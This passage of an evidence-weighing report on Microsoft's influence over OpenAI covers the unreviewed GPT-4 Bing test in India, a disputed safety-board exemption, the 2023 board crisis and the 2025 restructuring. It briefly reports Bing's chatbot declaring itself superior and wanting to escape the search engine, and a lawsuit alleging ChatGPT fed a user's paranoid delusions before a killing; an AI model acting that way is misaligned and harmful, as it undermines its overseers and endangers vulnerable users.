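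Ilya Sutskever's support for this point carries some weight because he had helped to remove Altman in 2023. When the judge asked him whether the technology could have become powerful without substantial capital, he said, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He told her that the difference between having money and not having it was "the difference between an ant and a cat".

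Microsoft's defence is that it took a risk nobody else would take. Nadella said that no one else had been willing to fund OpenAI. He called the partnership a "win-win" and said it had created one of the largest nonprofits in the world and given millions of people AI tools. Under cross-examination he acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, nor of any grants or research it had produced.

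OpenAI's need for money is a good answer to the charge that its leaders became commercial out of greed, but it doesn't rule out investor influence. A lab with several willing investors can refuse a condition it thinks unsafe and go to another investor. If Nadella is right that OpenAI had only one, refusing Microsoft might have meant giving up the next generation of models, which makes it easier to understand why Altman offered in 2021 to move so far from the term sheet.

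## The GPT-4 test in India and the Deployment Safety Board

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next large language model, on users of its Bing search engine in India without prior review by the Deployment Safety Board, a safety panel the two companies ran jointly. Microsoft has admitted skipping this review, whereas none of the revenue exhibits shows anyone skipping a safety step.

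### The joint board

Microsoft had a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could also release OpenAI's models to the public. OpenAI's staff might spend months testing a model and then find it already running in a Microsoft product. The Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel meant to review models before release, could prevent this if both companies brought their plans to it.

Microsoft (2023) described the board to the British government, which had asked AI companies for their safety policies ahead of that year's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one was supposed to go to the board for review before its "first release or downstream deployment". The latter presumably means putting a model into another product, as Microsoft did with Bing. Part of the board's job was to find out what the model could do.

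Microsoft wrote in the same document that the board's processes dated from 2021 and that the companies had applied them to several advanced models, including GPT-4. The companies did review GPT-4, but an official reading the document in 2023 would have had no reason to suspect that Microsoft had already let the public use an early version without a review.

The main published accounts identify the two companies behind the board but not its members. They also do not explain how many seats each company had, how disagreements were handled, or whether a refusal was binding. If OpenAI's members could stop a Microsoft launch, the board limited what OpenAI's largest investor could do with OpenAI's models, but if the board could only advise, Microsoft could ignore it without breaking any agreement.

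### Bing's chatbot in India

According to Semafor, Microsoft said in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Microsoft had not disclosed this at first, and Semafor criticised the company for falling short of its own transparency principle.

One trace of the late-2022 tests is a complaint that an ordinary user in India posted on a Microsoft forum on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Willison, 2023, *Items tagged bing*). The user had found a new chat mode in Bing that was rude, argued, refused feedback and kept returning to an imaginary battle between its creator and someone called Sophia. One reply included the lines "I am perfect and superior. I am enlightened and transcendent."

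Microsoft released a new Bing with a chatbot to a limited group of users in February 2023, and the chatbot misbehaved in much the same way. It told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported soon afterwards that users in India appeared to have seen this behaviour months earlier. When OpenAI unveiled GPT-4 in March, Microsoft confirmed the same day that the Bing preview had been running an early version of it for five weeks, GeekWire reported.

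The forum complaint is good evidence that a badly behaved Bing chatbot was reaching people in India by late November 2022, because it was not written for a lawsuit or newspaper article. It cannot show that the chatbot was GPT-4, since the user could not know which model was answering and Microsoft had been testing others.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing, because reducing the inaccurate and strange responses might take time, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. The account in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* concerns Bing in general. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam wrote in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), a summary of The New Yorker's reporting, that OpenAI had advised against the India test in particular.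 If true, that would make Microsoft's conduct look considerably worse, but the summary is weak evidence, partly because it misdates Microsoft's admission by almost two years.

### Microsoft's denial and its reversal

The allegation about the missing review became public in June 2024, when Roose (2024) wrote in the New York Times about a group of current and former OpenAI employees who accused the company of recklessness. One of the group's organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, said that the company's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. He gave the India test as an example.

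Kokotajlo said some OpenAI employees believed that the version of Bing in India contained GPT-4. He had heard from others that Microsoft did not get the board's approval before the test. He said the board then learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

Microsoft denied this in the article the NZ Herald ran. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said the company first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. On the day the employees published their open letter, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) said that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. It counted the India test as Kokotajlo's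 only specific complaint and noted Microsoft's denial.

Microsoft then changed its account in a second statement, which the New York Times added to the article. Shaw said that after more research the company had found that Bing ran "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version of the model" that became GPT-4. A flight is a live trial on some of a product's users. Shaw also said the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

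This admission is the best evidence in the episode because Microsoft ran the test, had access to the records, and gained nothing by contradicting its own spokesman. The first denial may have been an honest mistake by a press office that had not yet asked the right engineers. But it briefly made a true allegation look false, and readers of the earlier copies could still believe it was false.

Shaw gave no dates for the trial, and by "small" he could have meant hundreds of users or hundreds of thousands. The New York Times did not report who had decided to run the trial or what the board considered when it approved it afterwards. Shaw's reference to a predecessor is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement to the British government that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. Perhaps the companies had a review process from 2021 and gave the panel its later form in 2023. But in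 the statement Roose reported, Shaw did not use this as an excuse. He accepted that the board had not reviewed the tests first and did not claim that they needed no review.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, gave her account on The TED AI Show podcast about a week before Roose's article. She said Altman had kept the board from doing its job for years by withholding information, misrepresenting events inside the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). She also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which she and Tasha McCauley later repeated under oath.

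On the podcast, Toner also accused Altman of giving the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. The joint board was one of those processes, so the accusation fits what happened in India, but it was general and could equally refer to other reviews. It is better evidence of how little the directors could rely on what Altman told them than of what any of them knew about Microsoft's test.

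Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker article of April 2026 also describes how McCauley learned about the test in India. As she was leaving a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked if she knew about "the breach". Altman had just spent many hours briefing the directors and had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the incident "just was kind of completely ignored". thezvi quotes the passage and treats it as confirming a story already in circulation.

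The passage, at least as thezvi quotes it, does not give the date of the meeting or establish whether Altman knew about the test when he briefed the board, although the reporters' wording implies that he did. If he did not know, an ordinary employee knew more than the chief executive about a partner's use of OpenAI's newest model. That would be a serious failing in how he ran the company, but a different one from withholding the information from the directors.

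In a video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026, McCauley said she had believed that OpenAI's nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in the San Francisco Bay Area. She said the structure could work only if the organisation's leaders kept the board informed. The directors were the only people at OpenAI whose job was to put the mission ahead of Microsoft's interests. Because they did not know about the India test, they could not object to it, ask for a rule against repeating it, or raise it in the negotiations over Microsoft's $10 billion.

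The directors also didn't know about ChatGPT's launch beforehand, though in that case only OpenAI had failed to tell them. Within a few weeks, members of the public were using two chatbots built on OpenAI's models, and the directors had approved neither.

### Campbell's testimony and the argument from precedent

Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and later worked on its AGI Readiness team, gave the most recent account when Musk's lawyers called her as a witness on 7 May 2026. She testified that OpenAI had moved from research towards products and cited the India test, in which Microsoft used GPT-4 in Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). She also said the model itself posed little risk, but the precedent mattered.

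The first half of that remark helped Microsoft and OpenAI, although Campbell had good reason to make the test sound dangerous. She had left OpenAI after it closed her team, and she was appearing for the side that accused it of abandoning safety. Her judgement of the risk is more believable because it went against her own side's interest.

Her argument about precedent does not depend on anyone in India being harmed. A review before release is mainly useful for the rare model that turns out to be dangerous, and nobody knows in advance which one that will be. A company that skips the review whenever it thinks a model is harmless is relying on its own guess instead. The habit of skipping reviews also gets harder to break as products make more money and delays cost more. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert on nonprofits, made a similar point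 about a different model. He said a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review, even if the model later proved safe.

A small trial can help a company find out whether a model is safe. Testers inside a company rarely behave like the public, and a few thousand strange conversations in one country may prevent millions elsewhere. The users in India did find the behaviour that later embarrassed Microsoft around the world. But Microsoft released the chatbot more widely with the same faults, so the trial had little effect as a safety test. If the companies thought small trials were harmless, they could have exempted them from the board's rules. The board's later approval suggests that no such exemption existed.

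OpenAI's lawyers challenged Campbell's wider criticism in cross-examination, asking whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Sutskever's testimony about funding suggests otherwise. Her view on computing power has little bearing on whether Microsoft skipped a review.

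### How many witnesses there are

By the summer of 2026, a New York Times investigation, a New Yorker investigation, sworn testimony, and numerous newsletters and news summaries had described the India test. Most of these accounts are not independent evidence. Madhyamam wrote that Microsoft confirmed the test after The New Yorker's article appeared, but Microsoft had already confirmed it in 2024.

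| Claim | First-hand evidence | Others who report it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft ran an early GPT-4 in Bing in India | Microsoft's second statement | Kokotajlo, Campbell, The New Yorker |
| The joint board had not reviewed it beforehand | Microsoft's second statement | Kokotajlo, Campbell, The New Yorker |
| A Bing chatbot was misbehaving in India by late November 2022 | The user's forum complaint | Fortune, Willison |
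| A director heard of the test by chance | McCauley, presumably | thezvi, Madhyamam |
| OpenAI did little about it | Hilton, and perhaps Kokotajlo | thezvi, Madhyamam |

The main claim is that Microsoft tested GPT-4 without prior review, and only Microsoft clearly has first-hand knowledge of whether it did. Kokotajlo heard about the missing approval from others. Campbell worked at OpenAI at the time and testified under oath, but the reports of her testimony do not explain whether she had seen records of the test or heard about it from colleagues.

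The test and the missing review are about as well established as anything in the public record on OpenAI and Microsoft. They rest on one first-hand source, but that source is an admission, which needs less corroboration than an accusation against somebody else. The evidence for what happened inside OpenAI afterwards is weaker, because it comes mainly from the memories of two former employees and a former director, all of whom have publicly criticised the company. Minutes of the joint board from late 2022 would settle most of it, but if they have survived, nobody has published them.

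### Whether Microsoft influenced OpenAI

The India test is hard to sort into the categories of right, pressure and effect. Microsoft's licence gave it the right to use OpenAI's technology, but neither company has published the terms that determine whether that right covered a model the joint board had not reviewed. No document shows Microsoft pressing OpenAI to waive the review; Microsoft went ahead without it. In one sense this is worse than pressure, because a lab can't refuse something it doesn't know about.

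OpenAI did take part in a later decision, when the board approved the test after the fact and, according to Kokotajlo, did nothing to hold back the wider release. If OpenAI's members were lenient with Microsoft to protect the coming investment, this would be a clear effect of investor influence. The timing makes this possible. GeekWire reported that negotiations over the $10 billion began in the summer of 2022, and the deal closed in January 2023, so OpenAI had an unusually strong reason that winter to avoid a dispute with Microsoft.

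But the members may have looked at a rude chatbot and concluded, as Campbell did, that it posed little risk. OpenAI was not being very cautious itself, since it was about to release ChatGPT without telling its directors. The evidence establishes that a partner skipped a safety step, but not that OpenAI lowered its standards for the partner's sake. No published message connects the safety board's leniency to the money.

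### The review that Altman said was unnecessary

About a year later, somebody may have tried to avoid the same kind of review, but this time no investor appears in the evidence. Mira Murati testified in her video deposition that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, whose account did not match Altman's, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth.

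The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. The name comes from a question that Musk's lawyer Molo asked Schizer. Molo went further than the quoted part of Murati's testimony, contending that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer was giving his opinion on facts he had been asked to assume, and the jury never decided whether they were true.

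Murati is a first-hand witness to what Altman told her and to what Kwon said when she asked him. Her account is stronger evidence than anything in the India episode except Microsoft's admission. But her conclusion that Altman lied is an inference, since he might have misunderstood the lawyers, or taken a vague remark as permission because he wanted it. A written message from Kwon or Altman would be stronger evidence than her opinion of Altman's honesty, and one could exist, since executives usually put something in writing when they settle such a question.

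If her account is accurate, the attempt to skip the review came from inside OpenAI. There is no sign that Microsoft asked for an exemption or knew that Altman had claimed one. If the panel was still the joint board, skipping it would have excluded Microsoft's reviewers from the decision and removed a way for the investor to restrain OpenAI over GPT-4 Turbo. In India, the board should have let OpenAI restrain Microsoft. An outsider who saw only that a review was missing would probably have blamed Microsoft in both cases.

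### The suit over Suzanne Adams's death

In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in a California state court, accusing Microsoft of failing as a reviewer. Adams was an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, had encouraged Soelberg's paranoid delusions, including some about his mother, over months of conversation. Earlier suits over deaths linked to ChatGPT had named OpenAI but not Microsoft.

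The estate claims that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch the model in May 2024, one day before a Google event. It also claims that Altman overrode the objections of safety staff, and that Microsoft approved the release although it knew OpenAI had cut the testing short. These remain allegations from a complaint, which the plaintiffs' lawyers write before the other side has to hand over any documents.

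If the claim about Microsoft is true, the company knew of a safety problem and let the release go ahead. The estate itself attributes the rush to competition with Google, so the claim would not show that Microsoft caused the problem. How much Microsoft's approval mattered depends on whether either company could have stopped a launch by refusing to approve it on the joint board, which has been unclear since the India test. Records of the GPT-4o review would probably settle this, and the estate's lawyers have a strong reason to ask for them.

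## Microsoft's messages during the November 2023 board crisis

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023, about a year after the India test. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had left the board. Microsoft had no formal say in who sat on the board, but during those days its executives were in close contact with Altman, prepared a place for his team at Microsoft, and gave opinions on the people who would supervise him if he returned. Many of their texts and emails became exhibits in Musk v. Altman.

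### Sutskever's memo

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, played a large part in Altman's dismissal. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains plain-text excerpts from his questioning by Musk's lawyers on 1 October 2025. He testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". He took his concerns to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who asked for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email because he worried that it would leak.

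In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. According to the Piedmont Exedra, he also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". One section dealt with the Deployment Safety Board and Altman's alleged claim that GPT-4 Turbo did not need its review.

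Sutskever relied heavily on Murati for his memo. He testified that most or all of the screenshots came from her, including every one in the section on the safety board. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion Altman was supposed to have misreported, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. Murati was also his source for the claims that Altman had been pushed out of the startup incubator Y Combinator and that Greg Brockman had been "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe, and he did not check either claim. The memo therefore does not independently support what Murati later said under oath about the safety review.

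OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he regretted relying on secondhand knowledge. He called such knowledge "an invitation for further investigation", but said he had learned no facts since then that changed his view. Some of his knowledge was firsthand, because Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever also said that the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process. When he testified, he had reasons to favor OpenAI, since he still had a financial interest in the company, which had risen in value, and thought it was probably paying his legal fees.

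### Whether the dismissal was about safety

Kevin Scott gave his Microsoft colleagues a different explanation at 7:31 on the Sunday morning. He wrote to Frank Shaw, the company's spokesman, and others including Nadella, Brad Smith and Amy Hood, offering "our best understanding" of what had happened. He thought "the reality" was that Sutskever "had been increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam, over a variety of issues". The newsletter Internal Tech Emails (2026) published the message in *The fate of civilization is at stake*, under a heading that described it as the real reason for the dismissal.

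Scott was right that Altman and Sutskever had fallen out, but he described Altman as Sutskever's boss without mentioning that Sutskever was also a director and that Altman answered to the board. Three other directors had voted with Sutskever. Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that, according to Toner's testimony, Sutskever's and Murati's complaints had advanced concerns the board already had about Altman's deceit and his resistance to its oversight.

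Some evidence also supports Scott's view. Murati said in her deposition that her own concerns were "completely management related". According to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff during the crisis that the decision was not a response to anything in the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices", and called it a breakdown in communication. But Lightcap was not a director, and he had an obvious reason to calm staff and customers.

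The directors seem to have acted mainly because they could not trust what Altman told them. One of the alleged lies concerned a safety review, so safety was part of the dispute, but this does not mean they disagreed about whether any particular model was dangerous.

Scott's email is useful evidence of what Microsoft believed, but he had no first-hand knowledge of the directors' reasoning and was helping a press office prepare its account. Microsoft already had a company ready for Altman by Saturday night, before Scott emailed colleagues his explanation of the dismissal. Nadella later testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the board's public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid".

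### The warning call and Microsoft RAI Inc.

The directors told Murati on Thursday evening that they were about to dismiss Altman and make her interim chief executive. On Friday she called Nadella and Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon Pacific time. Scott wrote that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck", GeekWire reported. According to DeepLearning.AI, the board briefed Microsoft shortly after Altman learned the news, but in either account Microsoft had no real chance to object.

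Nadella told the jury that a director should have contacted him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News. Contacting him might have been courteous, but the Major Decisions that GeekWire lists from the 2019 agreement do not include hiring or dismissing the chief executive, so the board was using a power that the partnership had left to it.

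On the Friday, Nadella said in a statement (Microsoft, 2023) that the company remained committed to the partnership "and to Mira and the team", and that it had "full access to everything we need". At 7:42 the next morning he texted Altman to ask if he was free. Altman was on a call with the board, so Nadella wrote "Call when done" and "I have one idea."

At 8:25 that evening he sent Altman a message from Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith's team had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary and could file them as soon as the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Microsoft could then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". The subsidiary would be called Microsoft RAI Inc., with RAI standing for "responsible artificial intelligence". Altman replied "kk".

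Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to absorb OpenAI's team. Most of OpenAI's staff held unvested equity, which Microsoft would have had to match along with their pay. The estimate was nearly twice Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI and came to about $33 million for each of the roughly 750 employees who later threatened to leave.

By Sunday the directors had chosen Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "to lead a new advanced AI research team". In the same statement he said he looked forward to getting to know Shear.

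Nadella testified that hiring OpenAI's staff was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for everyone to leave for Microsoft's competitors. At the trial he said, "We wanted to hang on to the band." The messages partly support this, because Smith wrote that Microsoft was ready "if that's the direction we need to head", which suggests that hiring them was a fallback.

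The fallback would have moved OpenAI's researchers from a company overseen by a nonprofit board to one whose directors answered to Microsoft's shareholders. None of the messages GeekWire quotes from that weekend concern the safety rules the researchers would have worked under.

### The proposal to merge with Anthropic

While Microsoft was preparing to take in Altman's team, OpenAI's directors were discussing a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about it on the Saturday or Sunday. He didn't know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. The directors then had a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began.

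Sutskever "really did not want" the merger. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. His account of their views deserves some caution because he opposed the plan and was already critical of Toner. He recalled an article of hers from that October as praising Anthropic, and had thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. In the same session, OpenAI's lawyer brought out Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and that organisation's ties to Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. The lawyer was presumably trying to suggest that the directors who criticised Altman had loyalties of their own.

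The merge-and-assist clause had seemed to cover this kind of merger, since Anthropic's founders presented their company as the more careful lab. But Sutskever did not mention the clause, and nobody has shown that the directors invoked it.

The directors would have needed Microsoft's agreement to complete the merger, and Microsoft would have had strong reasons to refuse. It would have lost Altman, and the lab on which it had built its AI products would have been run by the leaders of Anthropic, a company backed by Google and Amazon. Sutskever said that Anthropic raised practical obstacles but that he did not know what they were, so his account does not show whether Microsoft's veto was one of them. There is no sign that anyone put the plan to Microsoft. OpenAI's staff, most of whom wanted Altman back, might have prevented the merger even if Microsoft had agreed.

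### Pressure on the old directors

Nadella also dealt with the board more directly. Field describes 78 texts that Altman and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In them, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", presumably a new arrangement of directors. Altman added that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it "doesn't work" and that they needed to start preparing for "plan b".

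If Altman's account is accurate, Microsoft's chief executive had an alternative employer for the staff ready to launch when he told a sitting director that a proposed settlement was unacceptable. This is the clearest example of pressure that week, but the evidence is Altman's own description, and he had a reason to let Murati think that Microsoft firmly supported him.

Murati was either changing sides or had never fully taken one. She had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, but that night she told him she was "hoping Satya can help undo this". Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". By Monday more than 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join the Microsoft subsidiary, and Murati's signature came first.

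Early on Monday she texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". He replied "For real this time?", which suggests that he had already heard at least one false report that the directors were giving in. She told him that Sutskever had signed the petition. Later that morning Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support, so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk.

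Nadella was by then openly calling for change. Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*, reported on Monday evening that Nadella had signalled a bigger role for Microsoft in OpenAI's governance but had not made clear whether it would seek board seats.

### The text thread with and without names

On Tuesday 21 November, while negotiating his return, Altman texted Nadella and Scott about who might join a new board. Nadella later added Smith to the thread. The conversation became public in January 2026, with most candidates' names blacked out.

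In the messages, Nadella asked who would be on the board, and Altman asked whether a particular person "would be ok with you". Nadella replied "No." Scott gave somebody a "strong no", then repeated it as "Strong strong no." Other people whose names were hidden received praise. GeekWire described the exchange as "something closer to a shadow veto".

Because the name was redacted, it is unclear whether Microsoft was keeping out a critic of Altman, an advocate of slower development, or someone it found difficult. Anyone who already suspected Microsoft of working against safety could assume the person was a safety advocate.

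The thread became an exhibit during Nadella's testimony on 11 May 2026, this time with many of the names visible. GeekWire identified the main candidates.

| Candidate | Background | Who suggested the name | Reaction at Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google Cloud | Not reported | "Strong, strong no" from Scott; Nadella objected too |
| Bing Gordon | Venture capitalist, 14 years on Amazon's board | Scott | Nadella objected |
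| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Not reported | "Great", according to Scott; Nadella liked the message |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Nadella | Nadella's own choice |
| Ursula Burns | Former chief executive of Xerox | Nadella | Nadella's own choice |
| Anne Sweeney | Former Disney television executive | Smith | "Solid, thoughtful, calm", according to Smith |
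| Leslie Kilgore | Former marketing chief of Netflix | Smith | "Very reasonable", according to Scott |

Scott also listed Amy Rao, co-chair of Human Rights Watch, and several technology and finance executives. He offered himself too, saying he could quit Microsoft for six months, but added that he was "not really serious". Nadella gave the idea a thumbs down.

The names make it much less likely that Microsoft's executives opposed the candidates in the redacted thread because of their views on safety. The executives were protecting Microsoft's commercial position, since Greene and Gordon had worked with two of its largest competitors and neither was a safety campaigner.

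But the names also make the commercial influence look more substantial. In January, GeekWire had understood the redacted names to be those of people who "ultimately weren't chosen". In fact, they included Desmond-Hellmann, who joined OpenAI's board in March 2024 and was still on it during the trial. Nadella's suggestion may not have been the reason, since the new directors could easily have thought of her themselves, but the redactions hid the possible connection from readers.

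Microsoft objected to board candidates with ties to its competitors, which is a different test from whether they were independent enough to oversee OpenAI. A director who knew Google's or Amazon's cloud business well might have helped OpenAI bargain with Microsoft or find computing elsewhere. Ties to Microsoft did not seem to count against anyone. Kilgore had sat on the board of LinkedIn, which Microsoft bought in 2016, and Scott, a former LinkedIn executive, mentioned this while endorsing her. His list also included Jeff Weiner, LinkedIn's former chief executive.

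### Summers and the investigation

Altman eventually proposed a board of three, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo would stay. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join him, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the firing.

Smith did not like the choice of Summers, whom he considered smart "but so mercurial". He warned Altman, "Your future would be decided by Larry," and called this too risky. Altman said he would accept Summers given where things stood. He wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night, and Altman sent the number.

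Microsoft's doubts about Summers did not keep him off the board. But the new directors' first task would be to judge Altman's conduct, and Smith, Microsoft's president, was assessing Summers by the danger he posed to Altman. Altman was meanwhile consulting Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, about who should oversee the investigation into him.

This doesn't prove that the investigation was lenient. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman dismissed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but said he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. GeekWire does not report whether Nadella reached Summers that night or what they discussed.

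Once they had settled on a board, Altman thanked the Microsoft executives for their "partnership and trust" and said he was excited to reach "a long-term configuration you can really depend on". Nadella reacted to the message with a heart. In public that night, he said Microsoft was "encouraged by the changes to the OpenAI board" but did not mention that he and his colleagues had discussed the candidates.

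### Nadella's defence

Nadella testified that Altman and others inside OpenAI had started the discussions about directors, and that the board could have ignored his views, GeekWire reported. He said he had objected to Greene and Gordon only because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked why none of the directors Nadella had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem and that OpenAI needed a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

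The thread supports Nadella's account that Altman asked for opinions, which he did repeatedly. But Altman was a dismissed chief executive negotiating over who would supervise him, not the board, so an investor who answered him was taking his side. Nadella had also publicly asked for governance changes the day before and, if Altman's text to Murati is right, had rejected D'Angelo's proposal before the thread began.

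He was also right that the board had no duty to listen. But the directors were negotiating while most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for a subsidiary that Microsoft had created for them, so a recommendation from Microsoft carried more weight than one from an ordinary shareholder.

His answer about safety is probably sincere, and it matches Scott's email. But it is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the directors never told him why they had acted, because without knowing their reasons he could not rule out safety as one. He thought "jealousies" might have played a part.

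Molo also asked about a podcast interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, in which Nadella had described Microsoft's position relative to OpenAI as "below them, above them and around them". Nadella told the jury that he had been talking about technology, and reassuring people that Microsoft's AI would not vanish if OpenAI collapsed. That is a natural reading, since Microsoft's customers were worried about continuity. The remark adds little to the texts, in which Microsoft's executives discuss individual directors by name.

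### Influence over the overseers

Toner and McCauley left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat. Replacing these directors could count as an effect of investor influence if Microsoft's pressure caused it. Meyer (2023) concluded in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Microsoft had come out well.

Microsoft's part in causing Altman's reinstatement is harder to isolate. Sutskever told the jury that he reversed his position because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary". Much of that instability came from the staff. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had already told Altman and Brockman they would resign, so the revolt was under way before Nadella's Sunday announcement. Those employees might have followed Altman to a new company of his own.

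Microsoft made the employees' threat to quit easier to carry out, because they could sign the letter knowing that one of the richest companies in the world had offered them jobs. The threat alone had not moved the board on Sunday night, when Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep his "hand" off AGI. According to Sutskever, Toner had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. It is not clear from the exhibits what persuaded Toner and McCauley to step down by Tuesday. A message from either of them naming Microsoft's offer as the reason would come close to proving that it affected their decision.

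On present evidence, Microsoft was probably one of several forces that helped change who oversaw OpenAI. There is no comparable evidence that it changed how OpenAI tested or released a model. By the time of the trial, the nonprofit's board had gained technical expertise in safety through Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chaired its safety committee.

### OpenAI's other investors

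The exhibits contain far less about the venture capital funds and other investors in the capped-profit company than about Microsoft. The directors did not notify these investors of the dismissal, according to DeepLearning.AI. Fortune later reported that investors demanded greater protection for their money, but that report covers what they told Altman after the crisis, not what they did during it. Microsoft was the only investor on trial, and Musk's lawyers had the most reason to show the jury its executives' messages.

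Other investors may well have been calling Altman or the directors that weekend. On Sunday night, while waiting for news from the board, Altman asked Murati for a hint because "satya and others" were anxious. He did not name the others, who could have been investors, colleagues or his own advisers.

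## Investor conditions on OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

After Altman returned, OpenAI's investors wanted protection from another board like the one that had dismissed him. They got part of that protection in the October 2025 recapitalisation. Two investors could hold up the recapitalisation, one by withholding money and the other by refusing consent.

### The first plan

OpenAI announced its restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. The project was called Project Watershed inside the company, according to GeekWire. A new public benefit corporation would run OpenAI's business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a shareholder with no special say over how OpenAI tested or released its models.

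OpenAI (2024) openly explained the restructuring by saying that investors wanted to back the company but, at this scale, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that its board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". OpenAI was now describing as a defect a safeguard that the 2019 structure had deliberately included to put the mission first.

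This is an unusually direct statement that investors' wishes were changing a lab's governance. OpenAI was also trying to persuade regulators to accept the plan, so it had a strong reason to claim that it had no choice. The terms of its next investment show that the claim was at least partly true.

### SoftBank's deadline

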